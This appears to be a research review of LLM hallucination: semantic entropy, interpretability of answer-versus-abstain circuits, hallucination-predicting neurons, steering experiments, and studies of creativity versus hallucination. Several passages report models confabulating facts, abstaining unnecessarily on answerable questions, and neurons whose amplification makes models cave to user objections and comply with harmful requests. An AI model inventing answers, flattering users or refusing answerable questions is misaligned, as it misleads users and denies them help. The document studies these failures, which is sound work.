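Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct. A model asked ten times to name a city in Portugal could give ten different correct answers, and the entropy would be at its maximum of 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues note that they do not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in what is being described. The formula gives ten different invented birthdays, a case of epistemic uncertainty, the same score as ten different Portuguese cities, a case of aleatoric uncertainty.

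Even some questions about dates have more than one defensible answer. Two dates have been published for Mother Teresa's birth, and the best reply would mention both. A model that has learned both dates and gives each in half of its answers has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats.

Someone who asks for a new experiment usually wants the answers to differ. Ten different proposals would have an entropy of 2.30, the same as ten invented birthdays, whether all were worthless or several were excellent. A low score would not be a better sign, because it would mean the model keeps proposing much the same thing. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers involved a river. Agreement like this shows that an idea is typical, which makes it unlikely to be new.

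For open-ended requests, semantic entropy measures how varied the answers are. A system that refused to answer whenever entropy was high would suppress its most varied suggestions, including any original synthesis among them. A filter that kept only the most common answer would have the same effect.

### Checking the facts inside an idea

An idea usually rests on factual claims, many of which have one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues developed a way to check claims separately, though they used it on biographies, not ideas. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false.

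For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Generating each sentence again would not have worked, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described their job. For each question, the software calculated the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the six results to score the claim. If more than half of the answers to a question said that the information was unknown or unavailable, that question got the highest possible entropy.

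This method detected false claims better than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small and the model is now old. Errors came mainly from questions that missed the point of the claim. The method also needs 18 short answers per claim, so a research proposal with ten factual claims would need 180.

Chakrabarti used a version that needs less computation and compares each claim with 25 complete replies to the same prompt. A small model classifies each reply as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy over these three groups. If none of the 25 replies mentions the claim, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, just as if all 25 had supported it. New ideas are likely to contain details that other replies don't mention, so Farquhar and colleagues' method of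 asking direct questions suits them better.

Suppose a model proposes removing the STARD10 protein from liver cells and then treating them with a drug that blocks the mTOR pathway, on the grounds that STARD10 normally inhibits mTOR. Asking for a proposal again would produce different experiments, but that variation doesn't show whether this one is sound. The question "What does STARD10 do?" has a correct answer, though, and Llama 2 gave conflicting answers when asked it repeatedly. Such disagreement would mark the proposal's main premise as a probable confabulation before anyone began the experiment.

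The check covers only the premises. If the model repeats a false premise on every draw, the proposal passes. Even if every premise is true, the experiment may be impractical, pointless or already done. The predicted result of a new experiment can't be checked this way either, because nobody has done the experiment. The model may predict the same outcome on every draw because that outcome is obvious, and an experiment whose predicted outcome varies between draws may be worth doing.

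| Kind of question | If the answers agree | If the answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer: "When was she born?" | Probably true, but possibly a consistent error | Probably confabulation |
| Several right answers: "Name a city in Portugal" | The model has a favourite answer | All the answers may be true, so each needs its own check |
| No known answer | An abstention or a repeated invention | Probably confabulation |
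| Open request: "Suggest a new experiment" | A typical idea, with little variety | Possibly the variety the user wants, of unknown quality |
| A factual premise inside an idea: "What does STARD10 do?" | Probably sound, but possibly a consistent error | The premise is doubtful and needs checking |

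## Inside the model: how it decides to answer or to say it does not know

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but not why it answered instead of saying "I don't know". When a chat model lacks a fact, it usually begins its reply with either a guess or a statement that it doesn't know, and the scores for the first few tokens determine which is more likely. Researchers have traced part of the calculation behind those scores. Here, a model's "decision" to answer means the result of that calculation and doesn't imply a conscious choice.

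### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as basketball. They then mapped which features strengthen or weaken others and which tokens each feature makes more likely.

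The researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, and by the basketball player Michael Jordan.

| Step | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| The chat format activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question. | Active | Active at first |
| The model processes the name. | Features for unfamiliar names strengthen "can't answer". | Features about Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress "can't answer". |
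| The word "sport" raises the scores of the names of sports. | "Can't answer" outweighs them. | Nothing outweighs them, and the features about Jordan favour basketball. |
| Reply | An apology that it can't find a record of him | "Basketball" |

In chats, this model's default is therefore to say it does not know, and a familiar name switches that default off. Without the chat format, the model behaves more like a base model. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball".

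To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model stopped apologising and, Anthropic reports, answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

Other tests supported this circuit less well. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan, and most of the successful changes had to be much larger than natural activations. The circuit is probably a real part of the mechanism, but the analysis leaves out other parts.

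### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it responded that it could not confidently name one.

The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model abstained. The error apparently began when the model treated recognition of the name as a sign that it had the answer. With abstention suppressed, it guessed a deep-learning paper, which was plausible because Karpathy is a deep-learning researcher.

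Recognising a name is a reasonable shortcut, because the model has usually learned facts about people whose names appear often in its training text. But the singleton rate that Kalai and colleagues use is based on how often a particular fact appears, not how often a name does. A researcher may appear in thousands of documents when only one, or none, gives their birthday, and the shortcut is most likely to fail for facts like that. This might explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, who has published widely, but nobody has traced that model's activations on the question.

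### Steering towards abstention and invention

A similar signal exists in open models. For *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Some directions were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best directions separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

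Steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" direction made it abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names in each category. It also made the model abstain on some known names. The model normally answered correctly that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but when steered it answered that it couldn't provide such details.

Steering with the "known" direction could have the opposite effect. The model normally abstained when asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but when steered, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. On average, though, steering with this direction reduced abstention only slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced it much more. The steering vectors were about twice as large as the activations the researchers added them to. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

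The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some carry facts about a person from the name to the end of the sentence. In Gemma, these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced that weight even for a known name. The steered model may have failed to answer about James partly because less information about him reached the end of the question.

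Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the directions also controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Post-training seems to have connected a signal already present in the base model to a new kind of reply, saying that it does not know.

Models can also answer despite internal signs of uncertainty. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the researchers found another direction whose activity before the reply predicted errors, with an AUC of 0.73 on the questions the model answered. In ordinary text, this direction was active on passages about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

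### Why signs of ignorance don't always prevent an answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models answer when their activations indicate that they shouldn't. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using three sets of questions. The questions in one set had no definite answer, and those in the other two came with passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer.

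Their main measure was a margin between two scores, taken before the model had written anything. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin anything other than an abstention and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention. A positive margin favours an answer. Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

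The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.81, so the scores contained useful information about when to abstain. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every feedforward block, the other main component of a layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted the push, and they made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components (median 5.2%).

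Nguyen and colleagues divided these components into those that promote an answer, which tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention. Support for answering built up over about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The abstention components mostly acted after that and often failed to outweigh that support.

The researchers then multiplied the output of each group by up to three. The table shows the average effect on the two kinds of error.

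| Components strengthened | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Strengthening either group of components reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Raising the answer-promoting components to ten times their normal strength nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but raising the abstention-promoting components to even 1,000 times theirs did not eliminate unsupported answers.

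Removing the answer-promoting components made models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), the opposite of what the components' name implies. It also made the margin worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components must therefore carry information about whether a question can be answered, as well as pushing models towards an answer, so the two labels are too simple.

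A small classifier using the circuit's activity before the first token chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of about 0.53 on the same task, barely better than guessing. In Chauhan's tests of unanswerable questions, models often invented the same answer on every draw, which may explain semantic entropy's poor result.

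### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons, the smallest units inside a feedforward block, each producing a single number. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it got right all ten times and 1,000 it got wrong all ten times without abstaining.

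Researchers trained a probe to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones by how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words that gave the answer, such as a name or date. A penalty during training set the probe's weights for most neurons to exactly zero. Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the probe used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

The probes correctly classified 70% to 84% of answers to other trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures an invented medicine, the probes for five models scored between 72% and 97%. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than the one using random neurons.

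Gao and colleagues also multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from zero to three. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for, including by inventing an answer, even at the expense of truth or safety.

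The probes also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed the selected neurons relatively little. Both findings are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins before post-training.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Using between four and nine of Gemma's 348,160 feedforward neurons, prediction again worked well on trivia (AUC 0.81) and biomedical questions (0.97), but less well on a set of real web searches (0.63).

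The evidence that hallucination is located in those particular neurons was much weaker. Of the 22 neurons selected across Gemma's three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. If two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the probe on resampled data, the selections overlapped only moderately. Under a different penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top ones. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

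A tiny set of neurons can therefore predict hallucination, but many other sets could probably do it about as well. Switching off the selected neurons also had little effect on behaviour, lowering Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. If the neurons only caused false answers, accuracy should not have fallen. It could fall if they make the model more likely to answer at all, because the test counted abstentions as wrong. But the selection may also have included neurons that predict correct answers, so the drop is hard to interpret.

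### How much the opening words control

Not every model abstains by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. Every abstention was on a question about something that happened after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. The model never abstained on obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. A recent date, rather than a lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered abstention.

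This model answered by default, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B was closer to Claude and abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, noting that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to abstain on questions they had answered confidently but wrongly.

Kazei trained a probe on Qwen's activations just before the first token to predict whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer. The probe outperformed the best prediction from the question alone by 7.4 percentage points. He then steered the model along the probe's direction, in groups of 30 questions.

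Pushing the model's activations towards abstention, by an amount slightly smaller than the activations, made 97% of the replies that had been wrong open with words typical of an abstention. The opening was mostly "As", the start of the model's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% became real abstentions, and most of the rest still gave an answer. Inserting the opening words directly, without changing any activations, also produced an abstention about a third of the time.

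Pushing the other way turned 77% of the abstentions into wrong answers and rarely turned one into a correct answer, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. In this model, the direction controls how the reply begins. The result then depends on whether the model has learned the fact and on which tokens come next.

### Deciding to guess and drawing a guess

These experiments suggest that the activations before the first token largely determine whether a model will guess, and that random sampling then determines which guess appears. The invented birthdays fit this pattern, since DeepSeek-V3 guessed every time and only the date changed.

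Random sampling has more influence over whether the model answers or abstains when the scores for the two options are close. In a Qwen model, Nguyen and colleagues found that the best answer token for one unanswerable question scored 3.25 higher than the best abstention token. At a temperature of 1, this would make the answer token about 26 times as likely. With a margin of 0.5, it would be only 1.6 times as likely, so the same question could easily get an answer on one run and an abstention on the next. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also treats abstention as probabilistic, with a probability that depends on the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question.

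Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested the division more directly by running each of 61 prompts 20 times through Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. The activations before the model sampled its first token predicted how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination. The correlation was 0.78, which corresponds to about 60% of the variation between prompts, but it comes from a small sample and the most predictive of the model's 28 layers.

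The random draw mattered more for some kinds of prompt than others. Twenty-two prompts mentioned things that don't exist, such as "the Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics". Nine led to a hallucination every time, and eight produced a mixture of acceptable replies and hallucinations. Of 14 prompts with a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, 13 produced a mixture. For these, the draw determined whether the model accepted the false premise, and the replies usually diverged at the first token.

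The evidence for the division therefore supports a strong tendency, not a rule. It also comes almost entirely from short factual questions and from models that are small, old or both. Nguyen and colleagues checked their classifier on models with up to 35 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues studied one with 70 billion, but the most detailed circuit comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have long overtaken. Many of the experiments used greedy decoding, so they measured the decision without testing how often a random draw would change it. The experiments also don't cover long research proposals, in which a model could make a separate decision about each of many claims.

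Random sampling has little effect on the answer when the model scores one guess far above the others. After Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude's tendency to say it didn't know, Claude quite consistently said that Batkin played chess. A model can therefore repeat the same error even when it has no information about the person.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. For 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, the model had given a probability of at least 20% to first tokens that could begin the right answer.

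Those figures overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model would have reached "Smith". Cases in which the first token belonged to a wrong answer made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

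In one such case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split about 50% of the probability between "Saint", "St" and the beginnings of other accepted names, none of which had more than 24%. The token "Mos", which could begin "Moscow", had 31%, so greedy decoding chose it. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have started with one of the accepted names about half the time.

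## Whether creativity and hallucination share a mechanism: two experiments that disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku's guess that Michael Batkin plays pickleball would have been fine as a detail in a short story. If the same parts of a model invent details for fiction and for factual answers, then reducing hallucination should also make the model worse at writing stories.

In autumn 2026, two research groups tested whether creativity and hallucination share a mechanism and came to opposite conclusions. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues altered the internals of two models and found that making them less creative made them more accurate (*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, 2026). Tang, Li and colleagues compared 79 models and found that the more imaginative ones hallucinated less (*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, 2026).

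### Removing the components that help with stories

Glazer and colleagues studied two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first used two story tests to find the components that contribute most to creative writing. In one, the model receives three words and writes a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. For "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the story must not be about filling up at a petrol station. Software scores each story for surprise, which is how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. In the other, the model revises a story to satisfy up to 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result.

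The researchers tested every attention head and every feedforward block, cutting each block into quarters because removing a whole one damaged the text too much. To ablate a component, they replaced its output with its average output over a reference set of text, so that it contributed the same numbers whatever the model was reading. They ablated one component at a time, measured how far the story scores fell, and ranked the components by their average position on the two tests. The top ten in each model became its "creativity-critical" set.

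They then ablated components from this set one at a time while the model answered 2,000 trivia questions and 2,000 real search queries. The model used greedy decoding, so any change in its answers came from the ablation. Several ablations raised the share of correct answers on both sets. With one attention head ablated, Llama changed its answer from cataplexy to narcolepsy, the correct name for the disorder that makes people suddenly fall asleep. Qwen changed its answer for the host of the 2006 football World Cup from Italy, which won the tournament, to Germany.

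Ablating a component could improve accuracy by chance, so the researchers also ablated 200 randomly chosen components. The gains they report from ablating the creativity-critical components were well beyond what the random ablations produced. The answers did not become noticeably shorter, and the models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

### Steering towards creativity and away from it

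For their second test, Glazer and colleagues built a steering vector from 50 sets of three words. For each set, the model wrote one story from the original prompt, which asks for something unconventional, and one from a prompt that asks only for a straightforward story. They averaged the activations over each story at one layer, then subtracted the average for the plain stories from the average for the creative ones. Adding this vector to the activations at every new token pushes the model towards creativity, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

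The table shows the share of correct answers to trivia questions and the surprise score of the stories.

| Steering strength | Llama, correct | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

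Across the full range of steering strengths, Llama lost 10 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen lost 16, while the stories became more surprising. The steps in between were less regular. At a strength of +1, Qwen's accuracy fell by 7.5 points but its stories became no more surprising, so some of the loss may be general damage from steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that such damage can be severe. Across many target behaviours, steered replies scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour.

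Steering away from creativity made both models more accurate. General damage can't explain that, so this half of the result is more convincing. The gain is clearer in Qwen than in Llama, whose accuracy at −1.5 was the same as with no steering and rose by more than a point only at the strongest setting.

The researchers also built a hallucination vector by subtracting the average activations for correct trivia answers from those for wrong ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity vector was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. For comparison, they built a vector for positive versus negative sentiment from film reviews. In Llama, this vector was nearly unrelated to the other two, with a cosine similarity of −0.07 with creativity and −0.13 with hallucination.

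In Qwen, however, the sentiment vector had a similarity of −0.46 with creativity and −0.39 with hallucination. Qwen's activations have 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, and two random directions in a space that large would nearly always have a similarity within about 0.05 of zero. Vectors built by this method evidently overlap for reasons other than a shared mechanism. A similarity of 0.74 is still much larger than 0.46, but one control direction is not enough to show how unusual 0.74 is.

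The vectors also affected scores on two standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. On the Alternative Uses Test, which involves listing unusual uses for a common object, steering towards creativity raised Llama's score from 19.3 to 28.6. On the Divergent Association Task, which involves naming words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, steering towards factual accuracy lowered Qwen's score from 68.1 to 60.7 but hardly changed Llama's.

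### What the shared mechanism might be

Glazer and colleagues show only the creativity-critical components whose gains exceed the random control, so readers can't see how the rest of each top ten performed. The paper lists corrected answers for four Llama components and five Qwen components, so perhaps half of each set passed. That would still be far more than chance, since ten random components would rarely include four that beat nearly all of 200 others. But if the remaining components left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, creativity and factual error would overlap only partly.

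The random components are also a weak control, because most components in a large model do little on their own. The researchers chose the creativity-critical ones because ablating them had a large effect on stories. A stricter control would ablate components that matter just as much for an unrelated task, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

Some of the corrected answers had been true from the start but didn't match the required answer. When Qwen was asked in which decade of the 17th century the New Model Army was created, it answered "1645" before an ablation and "1640s" after it. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, it changed "clothing" to "skirt". Some of the gain may therefore come from following the question more closely. The instructions also asked for a single word or phrase, which left little room to abstain, so the experiment concerns which answer a model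 gives rather than the circuits that decide whether it answers.

There may be another explanation, because the researchers built the creativity vector using a prompt that told the model to avoid the most obvious storyline. A model steered with this vector may also avoid the most obvious answer to a trivia question, which is usually the right one. Creativity and error would then share a tendency towards unlikely continuations rather than an ability to invent. Questions about popular myths could distinguish the two explanations, because the obvious answer to them is wrong. If steering towards creativity makes the model favour unlikely continuations in general, it should also make the model repeat fewer myths.

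Other experiments with the same or similar models have had mixed results. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) changed weights instead of activations. In six models, including the two that Glazer and colleagues used, they increased the weights that were important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise". In a study with 720 human raters, the altered models' ideas for using everyday objects were on average about a third of a standard deviation more original, but less useful. One model proposed hollowing out a book and fitting it with strips of wood to make a giant marimba. Schapiro and colleagues also report that they could not separate divergent thinking from factual reasoning in the weights, which supports a shared mechanism.

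Attempts to correct errors by starting from hallucination have done worse. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models, again including Qwen2.5-7B, along a direction that distinguished their wrong trivia answers from their right ones. They tried six strengths in each model and corrected no errors. They added the vector only once, just before the reply began, whereas Glazer and colleagues added theirs at every token. Even random changes to wrong answers would occasionally produce a right one, so correcting none suggests that the steering was too weak to change much.

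The size of the component seems to matter too. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes switching off neurons whose activity predicted hallucination, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward neurons in three models. The hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ablating a quarter of a feedforward block removes thousands of neurons and can disturb many functions at once. The creativity-critical components may also be a few members of a larger correlated group, as Cavus and colleagues concluded about hallucination neurons. In that case, ablating them shows that the mechanisms of creativity and hallucination overlap, but not the extent of the overlap.

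### Scoring imagination and hallucination in the same answer

Tang and colleagues object that researchers usually measure creativity on one set of outputs and hallucination on another, as Glazer and colleagues did with stories and trivia. Tang's benchmark, Whiteboard, scores both in the same answer. It counts invented content as imagination if the prompt permits it and as hallucination otherwise.

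One prompt asks for a story about a broken compass and supplies a list of facts: Priya can tell left from right by touch, the marble floor has raised cracks, and the visitors must get out without panicking. In one answer, Priya feels the cracks and uses them as a map to the exit. The plan is new, so the answer scored highly for imagination, and it adds no detail that the list doesn't support. Another prompt concerns Otto, who can identify coins by weight and must return a lost pouch in thick fog. A model wrote that Otto recognised the coins as those used at a particular spice stall, whose owner knew the customer. Nothing in the prompt supports either claim, and Whiteboard recorded both as hallucinations.

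The other tasks include solving a problem with a fixed set of tools, working out the consequences of an impossible premise, proposing hypotheses from a table of evidence, drawing analogies and writing code. The scores come from fixed formulas that use lists of common answers and comparisons of meaning, with no language model as judge. "Hallucination" is defined broadly enough here to include breaking the required output format, for instance by writing an explanation before the code.

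Each of the 79 models answered the same 80 prompts once, giving 6,229 usable answers. Tang and colleagues divided imagination into seven types and hallucination into nine, and scored each of the 63 pairings in three ways, for a total of 189 tests. Each test was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both scores and −1 if the order is reversed. About nine of the 189 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold and required each result to survive two further controls. Twenty-three correlations passed, and 22 of them were negative.

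The strongest correlation was negative, at −0.81, between good analogies and false transfer, which means treating a detail of one system as a fact about the other. The only positive correlation, at 0.27, was between analogies and unsupported detail. It appeared under only one of the three scoring methods and narrowly met the threshold.

The pattern also held within single prompts. For 55 of the 80 prompts, scores varied enough to calculate a correlation across the models. All 55 correlations were negative, 54 of them significantly, with a median of −0.63. Random sampling did not cause the link, since the overall correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72 when 43 of the models answered at a temperature of zero. A single random draw is a noisy sample of how a model usually answers, so removing the randomness would make real differences between models easier to see.

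Two people then rated 6,640 answers for imagination and for unsupported content, making 13,280 judgments in all. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the software's scores, with correlations of 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination. The raters also marked whether the task allowed the unsupported content, and they accepted between 18.7% and 22.8% of it for every type of hallucination. Tang and colleagues reasonably conclude that no type is especially productive, but the raters still found about a fifth of the unsupported content acceptable.

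### Whether the scoring builds in the negative link

Whiteboard gives full credit for novelty only when the prompt permits it. An answer that breaks the prompt's rules can therefore lose imagination points and gain hallucination points for the same mistake. This overlap alone would produce a negative correlation between the two scores, even if imagination and hallucination were unrelated.

Tang and colleagues' answer to this problem is to report three versions of each score.

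| Version | How it works | Results that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Combines the measurements for each type of imagination or hallucination | 6 negative |
| Gated | Multiplies the imagination score by a number from 0 to 1 for keeping to the rules | 9 negative, 1 positive |
| Residual | Subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, and the reverse | 7 negative |

The raw scores are the best evidence against the objection because they leave out the multiplication. Their six correlations range from −0.51 to −0.60, so the link doesn't depend on the multiplication.

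The residual scores prevent a model from earning imagination points by fabricating, which guards against a spurious positive correlation between imagination and hallucination. But subtracting part of each score from the other also pushes their correlation downwards. If the two were unrelated and equally spread out, subtracting a quarter of each from the other would produce a correlation of roughly −0.5. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.81, comes from the residual scores, though the gated version of the same pairing is −0.72.

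The two further controls are partial correlations, which estimate how two scores relate when a third quantity stays fixed. One holds constant any measurement that appears in both formulas. The strongest pairings had no such measurement, so this control left their correlations unchanged. These correlations therefore don't come from counting one measurement twice, but two different measurements can still record the same behaviour. In the story task, for example, one measurement rewards support from the list of facts and another penalises unsupported detail. Tang and colleagues describe the strongest pairings as "a single operation read from two sides", and they acknowledge that their controls can't completely rule out an effect of the formulas.

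The human ratings, which don't depend on these formulas, show a much weaker correlation between imagination and unsupported content (−0.14, compared with −0.41 for the software). The 95% confidence interval for the human ratings runs from −0.37 to +0.11, so they are compatible with a moderate negative link or with none. Tang and colleagues suggest that a single rating from 0 to 4 may be too coarse to detect the pattern. Until raters can confirm the strong negative link, it is established only for Whiteboard's scores.

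The other control, which holds general ability constant, reduced the overall correlation from −0.41 to −0.09. This suggests that much of the link exists because more capable models do better on both scores. The measure of ability was a model's rating on a public leaderboard or, if it had none, its average score on the other types of imagination. Because that average also measures imagination, controlling for it may remove part of the real effect, so the real correlation could be stronger than −0.09. The 22 negative results all passed this control, but many of them shrank.

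Tang and colleagues also found no difference on either score between 21 "frontier" models and the other 58. This is only weak evidence against ability as the explanation, because they assigned models to the two groups by release date and product position. The frontier group includes GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is in the other group.

### One model and many models

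A skilled typist is usually both faster and more accurate than a beginner, but both make more mistakes when they hurry. Speed and errors are therefore negatively correlated across typists but positively correlated within each one. Creativity and hallucination could follow the same pattern, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Model | Originality | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, normal | 30 | 40 |
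| Weaker model, steered towards creativity | 35 | 46 |
| Stronger model, normal | 60 | 15 |
| Stronger model, steered towards creativity | 65 | 21 |

Glazer and colleagues did the equivalent of steering a single model. Steering either of the two normal models would show that originality and unsupported claims rise together. Tang and colleagues did the equivalent of comparing the two models, which would show that the more original one makes fewer unsupported claims.

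Tang and colleagues call their finding "a within-model regularity", but every correlation they report compares different models, including the 55 correlations for single prompts. In the main test, each model answered each prompt only once, so the results can't show whether a model's more imaginative answers to a prompt are also its less reliable ones.

The two studies also measure different things. Glazer and colleagues' surprise score rises whenever consecutive sentences differ more in meaning, even if the new turn makes no sense, so it is closer to a measure of novelty alone. Whiteboard would give a lower score to a turn that the prompt didn't support. Its measure is closer to original synthesis, although it checks novelty only against lists of common answers. The studies could therefore reach different conclusions even from identical text.

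Both sets of conclusions go further than the evidence. Glazer and colleagues describe the trade-off as a structural property of how language models represent and generate text, but they tested only two mid-sized models, mostly on stories, which are meant to be invented. Tang and colleagues call imagination an antidote to hallucination, but their evidence is a correlation between models, which can't show that increasing a model's imagination would make it hallucinate less.

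### Other ways of changing a single model

Earlier studies suggest that whether reducing hallucination also reduces creativity depends on the method, which would mean the trade-off is avoidable within a model.

Temperature behaves most like a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from several layers of four Llama models, using a technique that lets a model answer before finishing its calculations. Each question had at least three accepted answers. The hallucination score was the share of wrong answers, and the creativity score was the number of correct answers that differed in meaning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both scores. Layers that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, and some intermediate layers balanced the two better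 than the final one.

The definition of creativity is narrow, since listing several known answers to a trivia question involves recall more than invention. He and colleagues also found that the larger models scored higher for both creativity and hallucination, the opposite of Whiteboard's pattern. But they compared only four models, from three generations of Llama, so the models differed in more than size.

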